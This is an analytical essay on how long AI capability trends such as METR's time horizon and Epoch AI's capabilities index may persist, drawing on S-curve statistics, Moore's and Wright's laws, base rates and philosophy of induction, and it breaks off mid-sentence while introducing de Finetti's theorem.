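# Using the track record of other technologies to judge how long AI trends will last

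## Why forecasts of AI trends look to other technologies

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming it will keep changing at its past rate. It is one of the main ways of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), because several measures of what AI systems can do have risen along fairly regular curves for years. Forecasters can read a growth rate from these curves, but they have to get the date when that rate will change, or a probability for it, from somewhere else.

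Two forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving and still make very different forecasts if they disagree about trend persistence, meaning how long a measured trend keeps roughly the same growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the length of software task the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Length here means the hours of work the task takes a skilled human. Suppose both forecasters accept this rate and start from a round figure of ten hours. If the first expects the trend to continue for two years and then go flat, task length doubles about 3.4 times and ends at some 108 hours, or under three weeks of full-time work. If the second expects it to continue for ten years, task length doubles about 17 times and ends at roughly 1.4 million hours,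 which is more than 700 working years.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(gt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, g the growth rate and t the time in years; the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. If the number of components on a chip goes 50, 100, 200, 400 in successive years, it is growing exponentially. On an ordinary chart, this series looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the step from 50 to 100 is as tall as the step from 5,000 to 10,000, and the series becomes a straight line with slope g. Forecasters who expect an exponential trend to continue usually mean that this straight line will continue.

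It cannot do so forever. An S-curve starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, also called an asymptote. The total number of cases in an epidemic is the textbook example, since an infection runs out of people to infect. The commonest form is the logistic curve, or sigmoid:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of it. The growth rate at any point is g(1 − y/K). At 1% of the ceiling, the curve therefore still grows at 99% of its original rate. At 10% it grows at 90% of that rate, and at the halfway mark it grows at half. An S-curve far below its ceiling is therefore almost impossible to tell from an exponential.

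A long trend may also consist of several S-curves in a row. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine each improved, hit a limit and gave way to the next, until the record stalled near 3,500 km/h.

### Priors, base rates and reference classes

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives to each possibility before considering the data. Updating is revising that probability using the data. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds between two possibilities equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under the first possibility to its probability under the second.

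Suppose the first forecaster puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the trend will break after two years rather than after ten. The data so far were equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. (This is exact for a sudden break and nearly so for an S-curve far below its ceiling.) Now suppose that three years pass and a new model falls on the old trend line, a result with a probability of 0.6 if the trend is long-lived and 0.1 if it is not. The odds drop to 4 × 0.1/0.6, or about 0.67 to 1, and the probability of the early break falls from 80% to 40%. Enough data will eventually settle the question, but by then the forecast will have lost most of its use. Until then the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior, so the source of the prior matters.

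One source of evidence for a forecast is a base rate, which is how often something happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. In an invented example, if a researcher found 40 technology trends that had each run for seven years, and ten of them ended within the next two, the base rate would be 25%. If the class were restricted to computer hardware, and two of 12 trends ended, it would be 17%. The base rate depends on which class is chosen and how its cases were selected. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists three sets of forecasts that predicted a flattening too early: United Nations projections of falling birth rates, yearly forecasts of solar power deployment, and a curve that a team from Wharton fitted to METR's data in early 2026. These cases show that forecasters do make this mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they were chosen as examples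 of it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Research on past technologies leans on two simple laws, both of which began as observations about a single industry.

Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, was writing about chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest had roughly doubled every year. The number stood at 50, and he expected 65,000 by 1975. Later researchers widened the idea to other products. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use the generalised Moore's law, the hypothesis that a technology's cost or performance changes exponentially with time, at its own rate. For cost C:

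C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

The constant m differs between technologies. Nagy and colleagues point out that beer production and offshore gas pipelines fit the same form as computers but improve more slowly.

Wright's law is older and puts production where Moore's law has time. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of an airplane in 1936 against its number in the production sequence, and on logarithmic scales the points fell along a straight line. His conjecture was narrow: as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer put it in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), it concerned a given model of airplane made by a given plant. In its general form the law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production x:

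C(x) = C₁ · x^(−w)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina fitted this formula to the labour that Boeing's Seattle plant put into each B-17 bomber during the Second World War and got w = 0.472. Since 2^(−0.472) is about 0.721, each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour per airframe by 27.9%. Mishina interprets the fit cautiously because monthly output rose along with cumulative output, which makes it hard to separate the gains from learning from the gains from larger scale using the data alone.

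Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at rate r, substituting it into Wright's law gives Moore's law with m = w · r. For example, a product that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and whose cumulative production doubles every two years, gets about 10.6% cheaper every year. A chart of its cost over time would not show which law applied. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied. If production growth slows, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

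### Two measures of AI ability

The two forecasters' chart plots the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's chance of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure is not the time the AI spends working, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that it does not carry over to all intellectual work. Equal multiples on the scale also need not be equal steps in difficulty.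 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A bend in the trend could therefore come from how the scale measures difficulty rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale of ability. *Interpreting ECI* explains that the research group Epoch AI built the index because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer rank them. The version it describes draws on 41 benchmarks and infers their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set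 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The scale is linear, so steady progress means a constant number of points per year rather than a constant percentage. When the index came out, Epoch AI noted that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

### What counts as the end of a trend

A trend can stop holding in four ways, and people who ask how long it will last have only some of them in mind.

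A technology trend can slow, stop, reverse or speed up. In 1975 Moore added newer data to his chart and, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, cut his forecast from a doubling every year to one every two years. The airspeed record stopped rising. The trend in direct labour per B-17 airframe reversed, with hours rising from 15,316 in August 1944 to 21,357 that December, while Boeing was cutting back production. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration in three measures of AI, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

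In this report, a trend ends when its growth rate falls below a stated threshold, here half its earlier value, and stays there. If a time horizon has been doubling every seven months, for example, its trend ends when the doubling time rises above 14 months and stays there. Yearly growth then drops from a factor of about 3.3 to less than 1.8. A lasting stop or reversal also counts as an end. A speed-up does not, although it can make a forecast just as wrong.

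Each part of the definition affects how some real case is classified. The word "lasting" excludes the rise in solar electricity costs that Nagy and colleagues saw near the end of their data, which industry experts expected to be brief. The threshold matters for Moore's revision, which falls exactly on it because it halved the growth rate. The "earlier value" needs a date because the choice of date can change whether a slowdown counts. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace. On a logarithmic scale, threefold growth is 48% of tenfold growth, so a return to the old pace would count as a trend end if the trend is measured from 2024, but not if it is measured from 2019.

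### Three positions on where the assumption should come from

Some forecasters would use only AI's own data. METR fits an exponential to the time horizon because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because a logistic curve fitted to the early part alone can put the ceiling almost anywhere. This kind of extrapolation has recently underestimated progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the trend from a best horizon of about five hours, allowed for some acceleration, and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she was already calling that much too conservative, after a new model came in at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66. In November METR's measurements were still following an exponential on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time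 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. AI's own data bear directly on the trend being forecast, but they include no example of that trend ending. Cotra misjudged the trend's speed within a single year, and a better estimate of the speed would still not have told her how many years to extend it.

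The second position uses base rates from other technologies. Nagy and colleagues state the assumption behind it: the processes that generate costs are the same across technologies except for their parameters, so a researcher can treat any one technology "as being drawn from an ensemble" and pool the data. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* surveys a decade of such work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. Pooling gives forecasters trends that people have followed for decades, some of them past their end, which AI's own series lacks. But the method depends on that assumption, and many people doubt that Nagy and colleagues' data, which are unit costs of things like aluminium and transistors, bear on machine intelligence at all.

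The third position is that forecasters should ask what drives a trend and when those drivers will give out. Moore did this in 1965. Besides extending his line to 65,000 components, he calculated that they would fit on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon and argued that no physical barrier prevented making them reliably. The LessWrong post applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has been taking a growing share of computing power, and that the extra speed this brings should fade once the share is large. With such an argument, forecasters can predict a bend in the trend that no past data point shows, which neither of the other positions lets them do for AI in particular. But the argument is only as good as its list of drivers. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* favours causal understanding where it is available, though it concedes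 that forecasters know what data centres cost but not why AI models improve so regularly with scale, or whether they will continue to.

For the part nobody understands, the essay uses the Lindy rule, which gives something of unknown lifespan an even chance of lasting as long again as it has lasted so far. In the essay's version, a trend that has run for T years has a probability of T / (T + t) of running for at least t more. Dating the AI trend from 2019 makes T about seven. The chance that it ends within two years is then 22%, and the chance that it lasts another ten is 7/17, or 41%. Both are below even odds, so both of the forecasters at the chart need further reasons for their forecasts. But the only fact about AI in this calculation is the trend's age. The rest is a claim about how long trends in general last, which can be checked by looking at trends that have ended.

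## What AI's own data can say about when its trends will end

The Lindy calculation used only the age of AI's trend. AI's own record also includes growth rates for several periods, error ranges, a published curve with its turning point in the past, and results from later models that test that curve. Forecasters can use this record to estimate fairly well how fast AI ability is growing, but they can learn very little from it about when that growth will slow, mostly for reasons of arithmetic.

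### Where the two measures stand in late 2026

METR's time horizon record starts with GPT-2, released in February 2019, so it is nearly eight years long. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks and published doubling times for both the old and new sets. Over the whole record the two are nearly the same, at 195.8 and 196.5 days. For models from 2023 onwards, the doubling time is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. From 2024 onwards the figures are 109 and 89. On the new tasks, the time horizon grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year over the full record and about 17 a year since 2024. The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the starting date, and for recent periods the choice of tasks changes the doubling time by about a fifth.

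The Epoch Capabilities Index has a shorter record, which goes back to March 2022 only because Epoch AI added an older result for GPT-3.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering). Models without this training have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that five points roughly equal one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year is about one doubling every 130 days, very close to METR's figure for 2023 onwards.

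The newest results are above that line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. A line that starts at o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then, so the record came roughly half a year early.

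Growth in both measures also sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year, and METR's time horizon began rising 40% faster in October. Progress may have sped up again since. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate includes unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

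If reasoning models stopped pulling ahead and the index went back to growing 6 points a year, it would be growing at 43% of its present rate. That would count as the end of a trend measured from September 2024, but perhaps not of one measured from before the speed-up.

### Whether the models have outrun the tests

The best models have been close to the limit of METR's tasks for most of 2026. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. There were few long tasks to test it on, so the estimate depended heavily on a handful of results and on the shape of the fitted curve.

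In one of METR's examples, leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks in machine learning research. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) In the other, more surprising example, METR assumes that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and its estimated horizon *falls* to nine hours. Without those failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

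The human times are uncertain too. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimated how long it would take, and about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With estimates this noisy, the tasks that appear longest do so partly because someone overestimated them. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

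Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out.

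The easy stretch of the scale that Fithian found runs from about two minutes to 30 minutes, so it cannot explain the latest growth, from about two hours to 12 hours.

By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer, and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none useful, although METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for this work, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work of this kind to remain hard to establish.

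In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the trend on test tasks is a poor guide to real work. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, with figures for research tasks inside two companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. We should expect some gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained and company work depends on context. The difference in growth is more serious, because a constant gap would not change the growth rate. A few months of data from one company can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a trend could end in one kind of work while continuing in another.

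### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Even perfect tests would leave a second difficulty, which comes from the shape of the S-curve itself. Take the logistic curve with ceiling K and compare it with the exponential that has the same early growth:

E(t) = K · e^(g(t − t₀))

Write u for y/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(g(t − t₀))) = 1 − u

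A logistic curve's growth rate is g(1 − u), where u is the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. Its level and growth rate are both lower than the exponential's by the fraction u. At 2% of its ceiling, the curve is 2% below the exponential, and its growth rate is 2% lower. A forecaster looking for the bend has to detect this gap, which is small for most of the curve's history.

Whether a bend of that size is detectable depends on how noisy the measurements are. METR's error ranges for recent models often span a factor of two in each direction. If those are 95% ranges, the standard deviation is about 0.35 in natural logarithms, or roughly 40% up or down. The table below assumes 15 models released half a year apart, independent errors of this size, and an underlying doubling time of 196.5 days. It shows the chance of detecting the bend with the best possible statistical test, assuming the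 bend's exact shape is known in advance and the false alarm rate is 5%.

| Share of ceiling reached by the newest model | Current doubling time | Chance of detecting the bend | Time until the growth rate has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 201 days | 5% | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 218 days | 8% | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 281 days | 18% | 8 months |
| 50% | 393 days | 40% | none |

At 2%, the test detects the bend no more often than it raises a false alarm when there is none. At 30%, with the slowdown eight months away, it would still miss the bend more than four times in five. In the last row, the growth rate has already halved, so the trend has ended if the rate stays down, but the test misses this more than half the time.

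The companies now release strong models more often than twice a year, which helps. But even four times as many models would leave the 30% case below even odds, and the real gain would be smaller because models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors. Systematic errors are a bigger worry. If METR is right that noise in the task lengths inflates the best models' horizons enough to call for a 30% cut, that correction equals the shortfall of a logistic curve at 30% of its ceiling. An error of that size, confined to the newest models, could hide a real bend. Correcting it later could make the chart show a bend where there was none.

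### The sigmoid of February 2026

METR considered a logistic curve in its original paper and reported that the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to level off, lay far in the future. Less than a year later, three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to slightly newer data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025.

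They said their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they offered no rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said a plateau was similarly well supported.

Ge and colleagues' main numerical evidence was the average squared error of each curve, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. But they chose the sigmoid to minimise this same error, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

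Whether a curve is fitted to levels or to logarithms largely determines how much each model affects the fit. Suppose a curve misses every horizon by 20%. For a two-minute horizon, the miss is 0.4 minutes and the squared error is 0.16. For a two-hour horizon, the miss is 24 minutes and the squared error is 576, which is 3,600 times as large. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. If each model's horizon were double the previous one's, a fit to levels would give the newest model three-quarters of the total weight and the newest two about 94%. Such a fit mostly describes the last few models, and a few points that rise roughly in a straight line look like the middle of a sigmoid.

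METR's data favour fitting logarithms over levels, because least squares on levels works best when errors are about the same number of minutes for every model, and METR's errors are roughly the same percentage. Someone who cares about errors in minutes might still prefer levels. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve can only become flatter over time. METR's line has become steeper since 2024, so no single logistic curve can reproduce it, whatever its ceiling.

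Ge and colleagues' second model treats ability as the product of two parts, a base model and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The reasoning part counts only for models trained to reason. When they fitted it to METR's results, the base part's inflection point fell in November 2024 and the reasoning part's in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened afterwards. They also prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the one before, grows roughly exponentially and then levels off once the last sigmoid has passed its inflection point. The growth rate falls each time one part levels off, so sustaining it takes a further breakthrough. Whether one will arrive depends on what causes AI progress, a question they leave to others.

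The simple sigmoid could soon be checked against later models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, gave o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes that August. The sigmoid's inflection point fell around the time of these releases, when the horizon was about two hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the implied ceiling was roughly four hours.

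Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. METR had added it in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, but it was not among the preprint's 15 models. Cotra puts its horizon at about five hours. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, two weeks after the preprint, and now estimates its horizon at 12 hours, three times the ceiling. That estimate is very uncertain, but each doubt about it, taken separately, still leaves it above four hours. The private tasks alone give just over seven hours, the bottom of METR's 95% range is 5.3, and dividing by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives 5.2.

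So the June 2025 inflection point was wrong. METR's original exponential was also too slow. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, they would have reached only about four hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. Progress was much faster than either curve predicted, but that doesn't show whether a plateau will come later.

The two-part model has been tested less. Its forecast flattened only in mid-2026, when the best models were already past the range METR could measure reliably. METR's November results, with longer tasks, still followed an exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. That counts against a plateau starting in July. But the table shows that a few months of data can reveal little, and a sigmoid with a somewhat later inflection point would also fit these results.

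### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

The February fit put the ceiling too low, as fitted S-curves tend to do. The first paper in Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), is about this error in forecasts of how technologies spread.

The method is simulation. If a researcher generates artificial data from an S-curve, the true ceiling is known, and so is the error in any estimate of it. The basic version uses the logistic curve and what is called the Fisher–Pry transform,

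ln(y / (K − y)) = g(t − t₀)

which turns the curve into a straight line with slope g, provided the value of K is right. Wagenvoort compares two ways of fitting: ordinary least squares, in a setting where the noise matches the method's assumptions, and non-linear least squares, where it does not. The thesis repeats the exercise with more noise, with different numbers of observations, with noise that is added to the curve or multiplies it, and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it took off.

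Standard fits underestimate the ceiling on average, and can do so even when the data cover the first 30% of the curve. The estimates also vary widely from one simulated series to the next. Non-linear least squares does poorly across the different kinds of noise. The February sigmoid was fitted with this type of method, by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves.

Estimates of the ceiling vary so much because a small error in measured growth changes them a lot. Since the growth rate is g(1 − u), where u is the share of the ceiling already reached, a forecaster can estimate u by comparing recent growth with early growth. If a technology is at 10% of its ceiling, recent growth is 90% of early growth, and the ceiling is ten times the present level. If the ratio were mismeasured by ten percentage points, a reading of 80% would put the ceiling at only five times the present level,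 and a reading of 100% would show no ceiling. ErnestScribbler's finding that METR's doubling time moves by less than 10% is reassuring for anyone estimating the growth rate, but an error of nearly that size can halve the estimated ceiling or remove it. This sensitivity may also make published ceilings too low, in addition to the bias in the fitting itself, because a fit with no ceiling looks like a failure and researchers are more likely to report fits that have one.

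Wagenvoort's remedy relies on estimates of the growth rate and the amount of noise, which are nearly right even when the estimated ceiling is not. The researcher uses these two estimates to generate many artificial series with a known ceiling, fits each one in the usual way, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raises the original estimate to compensate. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. For the adoption of solar power and electric cars, the corrected estimates point to sustained further growth.

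The remedy is less useful for AI than it sounds, because it corrects the average error but leaves most of the spread. It also assumes one S-curve with a constant underlying growth rate, which METR's record since 2024 contradicts. Forecasters of electric car sales can put a limit on the ceiling without fitting a curve, because sales can't exceed the whole car market. METR designed the time horizon without such a limit so that the scale would not run out. Wagenvoort's later work partly avoids the problem by using information from 120 other technologies.

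### The growth rate, the ceiling and the date

For a logistic curve, the time left until the growth rate has halved is

ln(K/y − 1) / g

When the ceiling K is far above y, this is close to the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings y needs to reach K. Each doubling of the ceiling therefore delays the slowdown by one doubling time.

AI's data determine the growth rate g to within a factor of about two, and more precisely once a forecaster has chosen which period to use. If the ceiling were a thousand times today's horizon, growth would halve in 3.6 years at a doubling time of 131 days and in 2.4 years at 89 days. Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more. At a doubling time of 131 days, growth would halve in seven months if the ceiling were four times today's horizon, and in seven years if it were a million times.

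At the same doubling time, the forecaster who expected the trend to last two years is assuming a ceiling about 49 times today's horizon, and the one who expected ten years is assuming a ceiling about 250 million times today's horizon. If the first is right, AI is now at 2% of its ceiling, where the best possible test in the table detected nothing. The second ceiling may seem absurd, since it would mean single tasks of more than a million working years. That objection is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of tasks and work, because METR's chart would look the same today under either assumption.

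## Which technologies count as evidence, and whether using them is analogy

METR's chart cannot show how long its trend will last, so forecasters who extend the line must be relying on something else, most likely on how other trends have behaved. Many of them would deny this because they think AI is too different from aircraft, chips or solar panels for a comparison to be useful.

### Why extending a trend needs outside support

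The argument that they rely on such comparisons anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who extends AI's trend to a future date assumes that trends of this kind tend to continue for that long.
2. AI's own record is not enough to support this assumption.
3. The rest of the support has to come from other trends.
4. So people who extend AI's trend while rejecting all precedents are still relying on precedents.

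Some forecasters would reject premise 1 because they treat a straight line as the default and think only people who predict a bend need to give a reason. But that default works in some cases and fails in others. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. One is that because some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, all samples do. The other is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all samples do. Chemists rely on the inference about bismuth, but nobody should rely on the one about wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton, a philosopher of science, concludes that an inference from past cases can be justified only by facts about its subject, not by its form.

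The argument "It has grown steadily for seven years, so it will grow for two more" also has the same form whether it is about the time horizon or about the airspeed record just before it stopped rising. A forecaster who trusts the argument for AI needs a fact that distinguishes the two trends. If Norton is right, though, premise 1 is slightly too strong. Forecasters need only a fact about AI's trend, or about some set of trends that includes it, rather than a belief about trends in general.

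Premise 2 rests on the arithmetic of early S-curves. Someone could reply that AI's record does contain evidence about persistence, since the trend has had about seven years in which to end and has survived them all. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a forecast. If every yearly chance of survival between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset, a trend that has survived n years has a probability of

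(n + 1) / (n + 1 + t)

of surviving t more. With n = 7, the chance of an end within two years is 20%, and the chance of another ten years is 44%. The Lindy rule gave 22% and 41%.

Much of the rule's answer comes from its starting assumption, even though the rule seems to use only AI's data. A trend-year is one trend followed for one year. One forecaster might start with experience equivalent to 100 trend-years in which 20 trends ended, and another with 100 trend-years in which five ended. After seven more years without an end, they would put the chance of an end in the next year at 20/107 and 5/107, or about 19% and 5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, although both forecasters have used all of AI's record.

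Earlier trends in AI are closer to the time horizon than the price of aluminium is. They suggest that a slump in the field may not appear as a break in a capability trend. Funding and interest collapsed in two "AI winters", roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, but neither is easy to see in a chart of how well computers played chess. However, chess programs worked by searching through possible moves, and their ratings came from games, so using their record to predict how language models will do on software tasks already means treating one trend as a precedent for another. The many AI benchmarks that have saturated are less helpful, because ability can keep rising after a benchmark saturates.

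The main challenge to premise 3 is that causal knowledge can sometimes replace precedents. Moore didn't need the history of any other technology to calculate that 65,000 components would fit on a chip. But he showed only that the trend could continue, and its continuation also depended on companies being willing to keep paying for it. Causal forecasts of AI usually start from its drivers, such as spending, computing power and better algorithms. Each driver is itself a trend, and a forecaster who wants to know how long chips will keep getting cheaper will probably look at the history of chips. The forecaster then still needs precedents, but for the trends behind AI's progress instead of for AI's own trend. Forecasters can sometimes do without history. For example, they can forecast computing power a year or two ahead from the data centres already under construction.

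The conclusion is too strong as it stands, because a forecaster can also reject every precedent and go by intuition. People who extend AI's trend by many years, like people who expect it to stop soon, are relying on precedents, on a causal argument that covers the period they forecast, or on a hunch that nobody else can check. "Every exponential ends" is also an appeal to precedent, and it includes no estimate of when the trend will end.

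### Analogies and base rates

Critics often dismiss comparisons with other technologies as analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and infers a further one. Such an argument typically has one source case and many shared features. For example, AI and aviation both attracted heavy investment, moved through several generations of technology and produced a long series of records, so one might argue that AI's time horizon may stall as the airspeed record did.

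The philosopher Mary Hesse asked whether the features shared by two cases are causally connected, in the source case, to the feature one wants to predict. This is a better test of an analogy than counting similarities. Aircraft speeds stalled because heat and fuel costs rose steeply with speed, and few customers would pay to fly faster. AI shares aviation's heavy investment and successive generations of technology, but these did not cause the stall, so they are weak evidence that AI will stall too. A useful analogy would have to identify something in AI that limits progress as heat, fuel costs or weak demand limited aircraft speed.

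A base rate uses many past technologies, which need to share only one or a few features with AI, such as seven years of exponential growth, so no single case has to resemble AI closely. The peculiarities of the cases partly average out, and the researcher can measure how much the cases vary, which is impossible with only one. But if AI differs from every past technology in the same way, adding more cases won't average out that difference.

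Opponents of extrapolation can cite precedents as freely as its supporters do. Processor clock speeds are a good example of a limit, because they rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s. But the number of transistors on the same chips kept rising, so supporters can cite it as a good example of persistence. Anyone who picks one of these trends after seeing how both turned out is arguing by analogy, and their choice determines their conclusion.

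Much of the dispute over such comparisons has been about the phrase "outside view". The Effective Altruism Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* treats it as another name for reference class forecasting (predicting from the outcomes of similar past situations) and cites a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People later used the phrase much more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, lists things people call the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and objects that the rest benefit from the good reputation of reference class forecasting.

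Kokotajlo likes reference classes and wants people to name the method they are using. In the vocabulary the post recommends, an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since it may have fewer cases or weaker similarities. According to the post, people call trend extrapolation the outside view when they only extend a line, and the inside view when they also argue that it is the right line to extend. Forecasters who extend METR's line have judged it the right one, whether or not they defend that choice, because they could have extended something else.

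One reviewer of the post thought the distinction between inside and outside views was too useful to give up, and that misuse was a weak reason to ban the words. Another kept them because people use outside-view methods to look for patterns and inside-view methods to look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by the ban. Who is right about the vocabulary matters little for trend forecasting, but the underlying complaint is sound, because a handful of remembered cases is not a base rate.

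Kokotajlo also thinks it is backwards to argue that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has seen a takeoff, meaning a rapid rise of AI past human level. In Kokotajlo's view, reference classes work best where there are many past cases. Trend persistence is easier to judge this way because many technology trends have already ended.

### What it takes to put AI in the same class

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave an exact form to the judgement that a set of cases belongs together. Let x₁, …, xₙ record whether each of n trends ended within some period, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if the probability of any pattern of outcomes stays the same when the cases trade places. Only the number of trends that ended then matters, not which ones they were. De Finetti proved that someone who would judge any number of further cases in this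 way has to reason as if the class had a single unknown frequency θ:

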